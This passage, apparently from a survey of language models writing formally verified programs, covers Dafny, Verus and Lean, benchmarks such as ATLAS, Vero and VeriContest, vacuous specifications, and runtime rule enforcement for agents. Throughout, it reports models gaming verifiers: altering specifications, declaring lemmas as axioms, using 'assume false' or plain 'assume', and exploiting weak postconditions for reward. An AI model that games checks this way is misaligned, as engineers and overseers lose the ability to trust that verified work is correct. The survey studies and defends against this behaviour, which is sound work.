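2. Ask the model to fill the gaps.
3. Insert its text into the template and search the text for known ways of bypassing the verifier.
4. Run the verifier on the whole file.
5. If both checks pass, release the program. Otherwise, send the error messages to the model and go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of attempts.

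The withdrawal contract looks like this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Withdraw(b: int, a: int) returns (b2: int)
  requires 0 < a <= b
  ensures b2 == b - a
```

Here `requires` introduces a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition. Dafny calculates the weakest precondition (wp) of the code, which is the exact condition under which the code finishes with the postcondition true. It then has to prove

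$$\text{precondition} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{wp}(\text{code},\ \text{postcondition})$$

If the code is `b2 := b - a`, the weakest precondition is $b - a = b - a$, which always holds. If the code also deducts a charge of 1, the condition becomes $b - a - 1 = b - a$, which never holds, so Dafny rejects the program.

Suppose the model writes the routine that collects monthly fees and calls `Withdraw` with an amount of 15, without checking the balance. Dafny has to prove $0 < 15 \le b$ at that line but can't, because $b$ could be less than 15, so it reports that the precondition might not hold. The model adds `if b >= 15` around the call, and the proof succeeds. The error message showed where the program was wrong, as StruSpec's counterexamples did.

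A verifier can reject a correct program. Dafny passes its conditions to an automatic solver, but a program with a loop usually also needs an invariant, which the model has to supply. If a correct program lacks the right invariant, Dafny rejects it. Verus, a verifier for Rust, works similarly, while Lean generally requires the model to write more of the proof.

### Why an unreliable model can produce reliable programs

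A verifier is sound if it accepts only programs that meet the specification. For a verifier $V$ and every program $P$,

$$V(P, \varphi) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; P \models \varphi$$

The formula doesn't depend on where $P$ came from. Kleppmann (2025) therefore argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates nonsense when it writes proofs, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model retry. A less reliable model makes the loop run longer, but any program the verifier accepts still meets its contract. The theorem in the first section's banking example applied only to programs that meet the withdrawal contract. The loop proves that the released program meets it, so the theorem applies to that program.

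The engineer still has to trust the verifier, its assumptions about the language and the machine, and the specification, but these can be much shorter than the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the technical account of the Signal project by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, reports that AI agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of machine code. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, had to accept every proof against the approved specification.

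The trusted parts can still fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes, describes testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, with large numbers of generated inputs. According to the post, the tests exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support code that runs beneath the verified program. Dafny's proof also treats a method as running alone, so it doesn't rule out the earlier overdraft from two simultaneous withdrawals.

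Soundness also matters more in a loop than in a single check, because the loop keeps trying until something passes. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of being a real solution and a 0.1% chance of being a bypass that the checks miss. Then about 9% of the released programs will be bypasses. On a harder task, where the chance of a real solution is 0.01%, the share rises to 91%. Allowing more attempts produces more releases but doesn't change these shares.

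### Keeping the contract fixed

One way an agent can get past the verifier is to change the specification. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes an attempt to write only the specifications of a small logic solver and leave the code and proofs to an AI agent. The agent sometimes altered the specifications, or declared a lemma (an intermediate theorem) an axiom instead of proving it. Once it duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a revised version was equivalent. Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements separate from the proofs, because people easily overlook a changed line in a large update.

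*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that turns programming-contest problems with Python solutions into verified Dafny programs. A model first writes a contract and a set of tests. The pipeline then freezes the contract, and a model writes the code and proof.

The team found that models struggled to write only the code and proof hints when a contract contained several helper functions. The pipeline therefore lets the model write out the contract again, then compares the new version with the frozen one. Every method, function and predicate (a function that returns true or false) must have exactly the original preconditions and at least the original postconditions.

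Adding `requires a == 1` to `Withdraw` would mean the program only has to be correct for withdrawals of 1, so the pipeline rejects it. It also rejects a version without `ensures b2 == b - a`. But it allows an extra `ensures b2 >= 0`, because a program that meets more postconditions still meets the original ones. After this comparison, Dafny verifies the program, and the pipeline compiles it and runs the tests.

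These rules compare the clauses of a contract, but a clause's meaning can change while its text stays the same. One of the paper's examples requires a result to equal `isStringPalindrome(s)`. If a model redefined that predicate as always true, the clause would stay the same but require the wrong answer. The predicate's own postcondition guards against this by defining what a palindrome is. The tests would probably catch the change too, since one expects the answer "false". Bursuc and colleagues avoid the problem by inserting the model's text into a template, so the model never rewrites the contract.

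ATLAS produced 2,751 verified programs from about 12,800 problems. Its success rate was 47% on easy problems and 20% on very hard ones. (The counts behind these rates add up to more than 2,751, so they apparently include some programs that the final collection left out.)

Bakšys and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the programs, along with intermediate attempts and repairs. Its score on DafnySynthesis, a test of writing verified programs from scratch, rose from 15.8% to 65.8%. As with GUARD, training made acceptable outputs more common, but the guarantee still came from the check.

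### When the loop doesn't finish

The guarantee covers only the programs that the loop releases. If the model never finds an acceptable one, the engineer gets no program. As with rejection sampling, the number of attempts needed grows as the success rate falls. If no program can meet the specification, the loop runs forever unless attempts are limited. The error messages may not show that the specification is impossible, because a difficult one can produce the same failed proofs.

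Success rates vary widely between models and languages. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, tested models on 77 classical algorithms, including sorting, balanced trees and shortest paths through a network. Formal-methods experts wrote contracts with the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Each run allowed up to 15 rounds of repair. The first figure in each cell is the share of tasks the verifier accepted, and the figure in brackets is the share that also passed a check by another language model for cheating and for the wrong algorithm:

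| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, one run | 55.8% (40.3%) | 26.0% (24.7%) | 9.1% (7.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini, one run | 41.6% (30.5%) | 7.8% (6.5%) | 5.2% (5.2%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one run | 21.0% (13.5%) | 7.7% (7.0%) | 12.6% (7.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, any of ten runs | 44.2% (28.6%) | 13.0% (10.4%) | 26.0% (14.3%) |

If GPT-OSS had a 21% chance of solving each Dafny task, ten runs would solve about 91% of them. Ten runs actually solved 44%, because the model solved many of the same tasks repeatedly and never solved others.

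Repair helped some models much more than others. Gemini's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the 15 rounds, whereas GPT-OSS stopped improving after about three. In Dafny, the models could usually write valid code and work on its logic. In Verus they often got stuck on syntax, and in Lean they had trouble finding proof steps and sometimes cited lemmas that didn't exist.

The gap between the two Dafny figures has two causes. Some programs passed only because of a cheat, such as an instruction to assume a contradiction, from which Dafny can prove anything. A search like the one in step 3 should catch this. Other programs used a simpler algorithm than the task required. They satisfied the contract, which didn't specify the algorithm, so the loop worked as designed.

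### The 2025 vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications and used the 10,868 that passed their quality checks. Most tasks asked for a single function, such as one that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. Models had five attempts at each task, or ten for a difficult set of tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Adding a description in English made no significant difference.

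The languages rank in the same order as in AlgoVeri's results for Gemini, but the gaps between their scores are hard to interpret. About 63% of the Lean tasks came from a collection with no counterpart in the other two languages, so Lean's low score could partly reflect harder problems. AlgoVeri avoids this difference by using the same contracts in every language, although it acknowledges that their shared form is less natural for Lean.

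Zhao and colleagues argue that the 82% gave too favourable an impression because many of the tasks were elementary. Their own best Dafny result, on AlgoVeri, was half as high. The two tests used different models and numbers of attempts, so task difficulty may not explain the whole gap. But the algorithms in AlgoVeri require a different kind of reasoning. It is fairly easy to show that one rotation of a balanced tree keeps its items in order, but proving that a complete insertion keeps the whole tree balanced requires an invariant that covers every node.

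### Functions that call each other

*Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced DafnyCOMP, which tests models on 400 programs of two to five functions each. The functions form a chain in 300 of the programs, and the calls branch in the other 100. The models had to write specifications that would let Dafny verify the whole program.

On earlier single-function benchmarks, leading models produced valid syntax more than 99% of the time and passed verification more than 58% of the time. On the chains, the best model passed verification on only 2% of programs with eight attempts at each, and most models passed on less than 1%.

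The compounding of failures in individual functions doesn't fully explain this. If each function had an independent 58% chance of success, a chain of two would succeed 34% of the time and a chain of five 7% of the time, even with a single attempt. The comparison is rough because the 58% comes from other benchmarks, but it suggests that connecting the functions is itself difficult.

Xu and colleagues identify three recurring failures: specification fragility, implementation–proof misalignment and reasoning instability. The banking program can illustrate each one. Suppose a method `MonthlyFee` takes a positive balance and returns the smaller of 15 and the balance. Another method passes the result to `Withdraw`.

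- **Specification fragility.** The model's contract for `MonthlyFee` promises only that the fee is positive. This is true, and the method passes on its own. But when Dafny checks a call to a method, it uses that method's contract and ignores its code. It therefore can't prove that the fee is at most the balance, and it rejects the caller although the program never overdraws an account.
- **Implementation–proof misalignment.** The contract promises a fee no larger than the balance, but the code always returns 15. The code and the claim about it describe different behaviour.
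- **Reasoning instability.** The model sets out to prove that the balance stays non-negative over twelve monthly fees. Its argument works for the first month, but for later months it relies on a fact that it never established.

The fragile contract shows why checking functions separately isn't enough. A contract must be weak enough for the code to satisfy and strong enough for every caller to use. In a chain of functions, repairing one function's contract can break the proof of another.

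### Whole repositories

By mid-2026, the best agents could verify much larger programs. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, built 43 Lean projects from real software, 30 of them from Python libraries and 13 from projects in formal languages. Together they contain 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. Agents had 90 minutes per project and could run Lean as they worked. In one version of the test they wrote both code and proofs, and in the other they proved specifications about existing code:

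| Agent's model | Projects fully solved, code and proof | Projects fully solved, proof only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

A project counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification. With code and proof together, the best agent proved 87.3% of all specifications. The average project has 63 specifications, so if failures were independent, the agent would complete a project of average size about once in 5,000 tries. It instead completed 63% of the projects because its failures clustered. The unproved specifications in a project typically depended on the same few missing invariants.

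Successful agents built libraries of lemmas that several proofs could share. In the fully solved projects, these lemmas made up more than 70% of the proof text. Other agents tended to fail on specifications that needed long chains of lemmas. When agents wrote both code and proof, the pass rate in these other runs fell from 84% for specifications that needed no supporting lemma to 51% for those with a chain of four or more.

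Agents sometimes proved more specifications when they could choose the code. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one and proved all 250 specifications. When the same agents had to use the original code, they proved 201. The simpler versions were correct but less efficient.

Vero protects its specifications more strictly than ATLAS does. The grader inserts only the sections that the agent was allowed to edit into a fresh copy of the project, and it rejects proofs that depend on new axioms. There are also checks for definitions that would make a proof trivial. These precautions were necessary, since the grader rejected the best agent's attempts as cheating on 14% of the specifications that the agent failed to complete.

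The benchmark also lets an agent show that a task is impossible by submitting a machine-checked proof that no program satisfies a specification, or that several specifications conflict although each can be satisfied alone. During development, this option exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. An engineer could add the same option to an ordinary loop, which would then sometimes end with a proof of impossibility instead of using up its attempts.

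Ten of the projects went unsolved by all four agents in both versions. The time limit may explain part of this, because the Claude models were still writing proofs when it expired. Vero also includes few programs in which the order of concurrent events matters, so its results provide little evidence about protocols like Raft.

### Proofs about 123 existing libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem applied the approach to software that people already use. The code came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source libraries by running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

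A fuzz test already contains a simple specification, because the program should not crash whatever the input. The team turned this into a statement about every input $x$ smaller than 64 megabytes:

$$\text{for all } x:\quad \text{size}(x) < 64\ \text{MB} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the program exits normally on } x$$

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 entry points across 123 libraries exit normally, meaning without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. An entry point is a place where a test calls into a library. The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks.

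The proofs concern compiled machine code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives their total length in its headline. OpenNET's Russian-language report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction.

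A proof can't succeed if some input crashes the program, so failed attempts also revealed bugs. According to OpenNET, Claude found and repaired hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. If a library needed repairs, the proof covers the repaired code, not the version people had been running. Some targets remained unproved, and Anthropic published their specifications so that others could try.

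The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers only the tested entry points, and a library can have other functions with bugs.
- It establishes that a program exits normally, but not that the result is correct. A compression library that returned the wrong file without crashing could satisfy it.
- It assumes a program that runs on a single thread, has a fixed amount of memory and includes all its library code in one file.
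- It relies on a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. Faults in real hardware are outside the model.

Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them at startup to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that Anthropic acknowledges this difference. Leip's team at the security company Zellic, working with V12, has since published a proof about a complete run of an x86 program that includes glibc. Even glibc's routine for comparing strings is much harder to verify than the one in the simpler C library that Anthropic's project used. It has 316 instructions, compared with 14.

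Zellic's proof assumes one specific processor and a single thread, and it still requires all the code to be in one file. It also allows the program to crash during startup, before its main routine begins.

### Which early failures newer models have overcome

By 2025, elementary tasks in Dafny were no longer a serious obstacle for language models. Bursuc and colleagues report that the success rate for verifying existing Dafny programs rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

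Low scores in Lean are also a poor guide to what current models can do. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. It is mathematics rather than software, but the Signal project used Lean to verify real machine code.

The strongest systems can now handle connected code better than the near-total failure on DafnyCOMP suggests. The Signal proofs and the solved Vero projects both depend on many results that fit together, but they don't show how newer models would score on DafnyCOMP, where models had to write the contracts between functions. Vero supplies its main specifications in advance, although its agents still had to invent the lemmas that connect them.

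Models still have trouble finding invariants that cover a whole system, as the unsolved Vero projects show. They also still try to bypass the checks, so the loop needs a protected specification however capable the model is. Proofs also remain expensive. Spiwack estimates that the proofs for the small logic solver cost about 100 times as much to generate as its code. The project went much faster than writing both by hand, but probably slower than writing only the code by hand.

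## Programs that pass verification but miss the requirement

If a contract leaves out part of what the user wanted, a verifier can accept a program that gives wrong answers. In the extreme case, called vacuous verification, acceptance establishes nothing about whether the program does what the user wanted.

*VerusEval* (2026) points out that every program meets its contract if the precondition is never true or the postcondition is always true. A model that writes its own contract can therefore pass a verification loop without solving the task.

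### Wrong programs that Dafny accepts

Suppose a user wants the largest number in a non-empty list, and a model returns this:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{ r := 0; }
```

The method has no `ensures` line, so Dafny has nothing to prove about the result. Dafny still proves that the method finishes and never reads outside the list. But for the list [5, 3, 7], the method returns 0 instead of 7.

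A postcondition can also be too weak to exclude wrong answers:

```
  ensures r >= 0
```

The program that returns 0 still passes. Two postconditions together would fix the answer:

```
  ensures r in nums
  ensures forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= r
```

A specification for finding the largest element of a list must require that the result is in the list and that it is at least as large as every element. If the specification includes only the first condition, a program can pass verification by returning any element. A program can satisfy the second condition alone by returning the sum of all the absolute values, which is never smaller than the largest element. *VerusEval* describes a machine-written contract with a similar gap, which required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the input.

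Contradictory assumptions are harder to notice. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, give an example much like this one:

```
method {:axiom} Find(s: seq<int>, x: int, lo: int, hi: int)
    returns (i: int)
  requires 0 <= lo < |s| && 0 <= hi < |s|
  ensures lo < i < hi && s[i] == x
```

`Find` has no code yet, so Dafny assumes its contract holds. Suppose another method calls `Find` to search the list [42, 43] between positions 0 and 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so no result can satisfy the contract. Dafny can then prove any claim, including that the element found equals 45, although 45 isn't in the list.

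In mathematics, too, a formal statement can be provable without matching the original claim. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a model had to formalise the false claim "if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$" (the right answer is 45). The model declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the false claim became provable.

Finally, a program can assume what it should prove:

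```
{ r := 0;
  assume false; }
```

This body passes even with the two strong postconditions above. *DafnyBench* (2024) counts such programs as failures, although Dafny reports 0 errors for them. A transcript in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) shows why a list of banned commands may not be enough. After an audit rejected `assume false`, the model wrote that the list did not mention plain `assume` and that it might use that instead.

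### Three levels of checking

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how common empty proofs are. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a pipeline by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, which writes programs in Dafny, verifies them and translates them into Python. They checked each program at three levels:

1. Dafny accepts the program.
2. The program has at least one postcondition.
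3. At least one postcondition refers to a predicate or function in the separate specification file.

The last check only looks up names, and takes under 10 milliseconds. In the table, the bottom two rows are percentages of the accepted programs:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Level 1: accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
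| Level 2: any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Level 3: refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Most of the HumanEval programs were nevertheless right, since 92.6% passed the benchmark's basic tests. The proofs simply had little to do with it.

These figures don't show that Claude can't write postconditions, because the pipeline never prompted it to. Claude followed the pipeline's example prompt, which contains a method without a postcondition and then test cases written as `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements during verification and checks them only when the program runs.

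The 1.9% figure also doesn't measure the share of meaningful proofs. The postcondition `ensures r == 2 * x` fully describes a function that doubles a number, but it fails level 3 because it mentions no outside definition. A postcondition that uses an always-true predicate defined elsewhere would pass. The level 2 figure is easier to interpret, since a program with no postcondition anywhere has no general proof about its result.

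On HumanEval, 80.2% of the programs with a postcondition passed the tests, compared with 94.2% of those without one. The other two benchmarks had smaller gaps in the same direction. The model may write postconditions mainly for harder problems, so these gaps don't mean that writing them makes code worse.

### Better-connected programs that still failed

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own pipeline, VCG, in which separate agents write the specification, the code and the proof. VCG rejects any component that fails level 3. They used it to write Rust programs and ran the fully verified ones on hidden tests:

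| Problems | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified programs that failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode part | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

Level 3 can't detect when a postcondition refers to a specification that is itself wrong or incomplete. But according to the paper, some failures may have other causes, such as the translation from Dafny to Rust or errors in the tests.

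A further result is more direct evidence of faulty contracts. Of the 1,545 verified VeriContest programs, 1,316 passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then compared the preconditions of these programs with expert ones and ran their postconditions on right and wrong answers. Only 535 of the 1,316 (40.7%) passed every check. The rest had given the right answers on the hidden tests, so the fault probably lay in their contracts. Some of those faults may be harmless, because a precondition failed the check unless it was exactly equivalent to the expert's.

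All these results come from one model. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 and also found that verification success and test performance measure different things.

### VeriAct and Spec-Harness

In *VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026), models write contracts for existing Java methods. The verifier OpenJML accepted a model's contract for a method that swaps upper and lower case. The contract guaranteed only that a lower-case letter becomes some capital letter, so code that turned every "a" into "Q" would have passed. It allowed any result for a capital letter, and its precondition excluded digits, which the method handles correctly.

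Misu and colleagues built a test called Spec-Harness to detect such faults. It replaces a method's code with one known input and one output, then asks the verifier whether the postcondition holds. For `Max`, the input [5, 3, 7] with the output 7 should pass, and the same input with 6 or 8 should fail. The test gives two scores:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{\text{right outputs accepted}}{\text{right outputs tried}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs rejected}}{\text{wrong outputs tried}}$$

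For these outputs, `r >= 0` scores 100% for correctness and 0% for completeness. Two similar scores measure whether the precondition accepts valid inputs and rejects invalid ones.

The study calls a contract "meaningfully verified" if the verifier accepts it and both postcondition scores are at least 50%. This is a low bar, because a contract can accept half of the wrong outputs and still pass. Even so, the results fell sharply on SpecGenBench, a set of 120 Java methods:

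| Method of writing contracts | Verified | Meaningfully verified |
|---|---|---|
| Houdini | 86% | 2% |
| Daikon | 18% | 1% |
| Language models with SpecGen prompts | 54% | 24% |

Houdini and Daikon are older tools that do not use language models. Houdini fills in templates and deletes every statement that the verifier refutes, so the surviving statements tend to be weak. On FormalBench, a harder set of 662 methods, Houdini's score fell from 54% to 0%, and every language model tested scored below 11%.

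VeriAct is an agent that uses Spec-Harness scores to revise each contract up to three times. The first revision usually fixes syntax and type errors, and the second tightens a postcondition that accepted wrong outputs. With GPT-4o, VeriAct improved the meaningfully verified rate over the best optimised prompts by 5% on SpecGenBench and 12% on FormalBench. But Spec-Harness was also used to evaluate the agent, so some of the gain may come from fitting the test.

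### Contracts for faulty code

Misu and colleagues used correct code, but engineers often verify code because they don't know whether it is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that people had written for programming contests. Three models wrote contracts in ACSL, a specification language for C, and the verifier Frama-C checked them.

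In one problem, the program must compute the number of cells in a diamond of size $n$. Given only the correct code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula $2n(n-1)+1$ into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. If the code had wrongly ended in $+2$, a copied contract would have verified just as easily. When also given the requirement, GPT-5.5 defined the diamond step by step, as the requirement does, but the verifier couldn't prove that this definition agrees with the code's formula. Across all three models, 22.7% of contracts for correct programs verified when the models were given only the code, and 18.5% when they were also given the requirement.

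For the incorrect programs, the models received the requirement and the code, but no warning that the code was wrong. Here a faithful contract should make verification fail. Wang and colleagues also ran each program on up to 40 tests with its contract as a runtime check. They combined the results with the verifier's verdict to sort the contracts:

| Contracts for 903 incorrect programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
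|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: exposes the fault | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong: fails, but does not match the requirement | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled: passes by describing the faulty behaviour | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Weak: passes because it requires too little | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 176 | 413 | 390 |

About a quarter of the programs received a faithful contract, whichever model wrote it. The verifier accepted 4% to 9% of the incorrect programs, and the contracts for these accepted programs were more often misled than weak.

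The automatic labels are approximate because running a program is a poor way to tell a misled contract from a weak one. A program that provably meets its contract should rarely break it at runtime, except on inputs outside the precondition. The human labels are better evidence. In a sample of 150 contracts, people classified 48 as misled and 27 as weak.

GPT-5.5's share of faithful contracts may also be too low, because it tended to write complex contracts that the tests couldn't classify. The team switched off reasoning for all three models, which may have lowered their scores.

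Wang and colleagues had the models derive a contract from the requirement alone, then repeatedly revise it using the verifier's messages and a language model's judgement. For incorrect programs, the revisions raised the average share of faithful contracts from 25.0% to 29.5%, though GPT-5.5's share fell slightly. When the code is wrong, the proof may fail because the contract is right, so the model can't easily tell whether to change the contract.

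### Running postconditions on wrong answers

An engineer can test a contract by checking whether it rejects wrong answers. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) did this in *VeriContest* for a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems with expert-reviewed contracts. They created a median of 2,610 wrong answers per problem by introducing faults into correct programs and altering correct outputs. A tool called Post2Exe turned each postcondition into a program that accepts or rejects an answer.

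The test exposed 60 incomplete postconditions. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is missing. The postcondition didn't require positions other than −1 to be non-negative, so it accepted [−9, −8].

This method finds a gap only if somebody tries a wrong answer that the gap allows. Post2Exe also couldn't convert 15% of the postconditions, such as those that range over infinitely many values, so people had to review them.

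*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) took more difficult cases from inputs that contestants had designed to defeat each other's solutions. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote specifications that accepted everything they should for 76.6% of 581 tasks. When the specifications also had to reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs, its score fell to 57.8%.

### Changing the code and checking the proof again

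Another approach is to change the program and see whether the proof still succeeds. If the postcondition is `r >= 0`, the program still verifies after replacing `r := 0` with `r := 1`, so the contract doesn't determine the answer. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) automated such changes for 794 real Dafny programs. A manual check of some of the changes the verifier missed revealed five weak specifications.

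*DafnyCert* (2026) goes further and looks for an input on which the original and the changed program give different outputs. This rules out changes that don't affect the output. But both outputs can be right. For example, if the user asks for any position that contains a number, the contract should allow several answers.

Verifying hundreds of altered programs is slow, so Tomb and Joshi obtain similar information from the original proof. Dafny's solver proves a condition by assuming it is false and deriving a contradiction. It can then list the statements it used. Code missing from the list is uncovered, which means it could change without breaking the proof.

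They illustrate this with a binary search that has no postcondition. The line that calculates the middle position is covered because it keeps the search inside the list, but the lines that return the answer are not. In the `Find` example, the false claim about 45 is not covered because the contradiction alone proves it, and Dafny warns about this.

On four code collections, the analysis increased total verification time by between 20% and 73%, mostly because of a few difficult proofs. The most serious mistake it found was a contradiction in Dafny's own background assumptions.

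However, coverage analysis would give no warning about the program that returns 0. With the postcondition `r >= 0`, the line `r := 0` is covered because changing it to `r := -1` would break the proof. The analysis can also miss problems because the solver's list may include statements that the proof didn't need.

Simpler checks look only for contradictions. *KaPilot* (2026) adds a postcondition that can never be true. If the proof still succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) similarly replaces a theorem's conclusion with an unrelated one. Neither check can find a contract that is consistent but weak.

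### Frozen specifications and independent review

Freezing the contract, as ATLAS and Vero do, stops a model from weakening it. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the benchmark's expert contracts and programs into 1,325 Lean theorems whose statements the model could not change. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours for $1,792.

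Freezing a contract also preserves any mistakes in it. The 60 incomplete postconditions in VeriContest were in specifications that experts had written or reviewed. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) shows how a model can exploit such mistakes during training. Some training tasks had weak postconditions, and others included a helper function that already computed the answer. The model earned full reward by returning short, trivial programs or by calling the helper.

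When the model has to write the contract itself, a trivial contract that verifies can score higher than a serious attempt that fails. *SpecRL* (2026) gives zero reward for contracts such as `ensures true` or `requires false`, but this rule blocks only the obvious cases.

A second reader may notice what a proof can't reveal, but current reviewers miss a lot. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that were wrong. That review was hardly independent, because the judge was also the author. *Beyond LLM Judge* describes a theorem that a model had translated back into ordinary language. The translation looked faithful, but a later review of the proof found that the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other. Tolmach and Klaus want people to review the specification and the model of the code, even if AI writes the proof. (Models make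 similar mistakes when they translate an agent's policy into formal rules, which the next section covers.)

### Is the model or the specification at fault?

Some of this evidence suggests that the models are weak at writing specifications. Agarwal and colleagues examined 187 tasks for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification and found that it could solve 153 of them in Python. It therefore understood most of the tasks well enough to program them, but not to specify them. In VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of problems and correct specifications for 57.2%.

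Other evidence points to the specification or the metric as the cause. Houdini, which uses no language model, also produces weak contracts, and vacuous proofs are an old problem. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites a report by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of formulas were trivially true in the first runs of hardware verification at IBM. In the reinforcement-learning example, the verifier and the model both followed the specification.

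A metric can also make a method look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 26% for GPT-5.5's contracts as a test of whether programs are correct, although guessing would score 50%. But they counted an incorrect program as accepted unless its contract was classified as faithful, even if the verifier had rejected the program. The verifier actually accepted 126 of the 500 correct programs and rejected 870 of the 903 incorrect ones. Using those verdicts alone gives

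$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{126}{500} + \tfrac{870}{903}\right) \approx 61\%$$

This is still far below the 91% that GPT-5.5 reached on a subset of the programs by reasoning about the code in ordinary language.

Holding the contract fixed helps separate the two explanations. GPT-5.5 produced a valid proof for only about 14% of VeriContest problems on its first attempt, which looked like a serious weakness in writing proofs. Serbanuta and colleagues' complete set of proofs shows that newer models have overcome that weakness on these problems. Lean alone doesn't explain the change, since Opus 5.5, working in the benchmark's original language, also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. These results don't show how well Opus 5.5 would write the contracts.

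Vempaty and colleagues changed the prompts, the agents and the programming language together, so comparing their two pipelines can't show whether requesting postconditions would have prevented the omissions in *Verified but Vacuous*. A more informative experiment would give the same model the same tasks with and without that request.

When a verified program fails a test, an engineer can diagnose the failure by checking the program's contract against that test. If the precondition excludes the input, the contract is too narrow. If the postcondition accepts the wrong output, it is too weak. If the precondition allows the input and the postcondition rejects the output, the proof should have made the failure impossible, so the fault lies in the translation, the test software or something the proof assumed. Vempaty and colleagues do not report how their 353 failures divide among these cases.

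## Enforcing formal rules on an agent's actions

An engineer can verify a generated program before running it, but an agent's actions take effect while the agent is still working. Runtime enforcement therefore checks each proposed action against a specification before executing it, and blocks or replaces any action that violates the specification. The model can still propose any action, so the guarantee comes from the software between the model and its tools.

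### Why the order of actions matters

τ-bench is a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Its agents have to follow a written policy, and the shop's policy requires them to confirm a customer's identity, by email or by name and postcode, before any other task.

Suppose the agent may open an order only after the customer has authenticated. If it proposes to open order W8855135, the call alone doesn't show whether the customer has done so. A filter that checks one call at a time would have to block every call to open an order or allow them all. The rule is a temporal property, so the software that enforces it needs a record of earlier actions.

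The rule also has to connect the data in those actions. If it checks only which steps the agent takes and in what order, the agent can authenticate Anna and then open Sofia's order.

### How Agent-C checks a tool call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system in which developers write such rules in a small formal language. In simplified form, the authentication rule looks like this:

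```
before(open_order(id), True,
       f: find_user(email),
       output(f) != "not found" && owner(id) == output(f))
```

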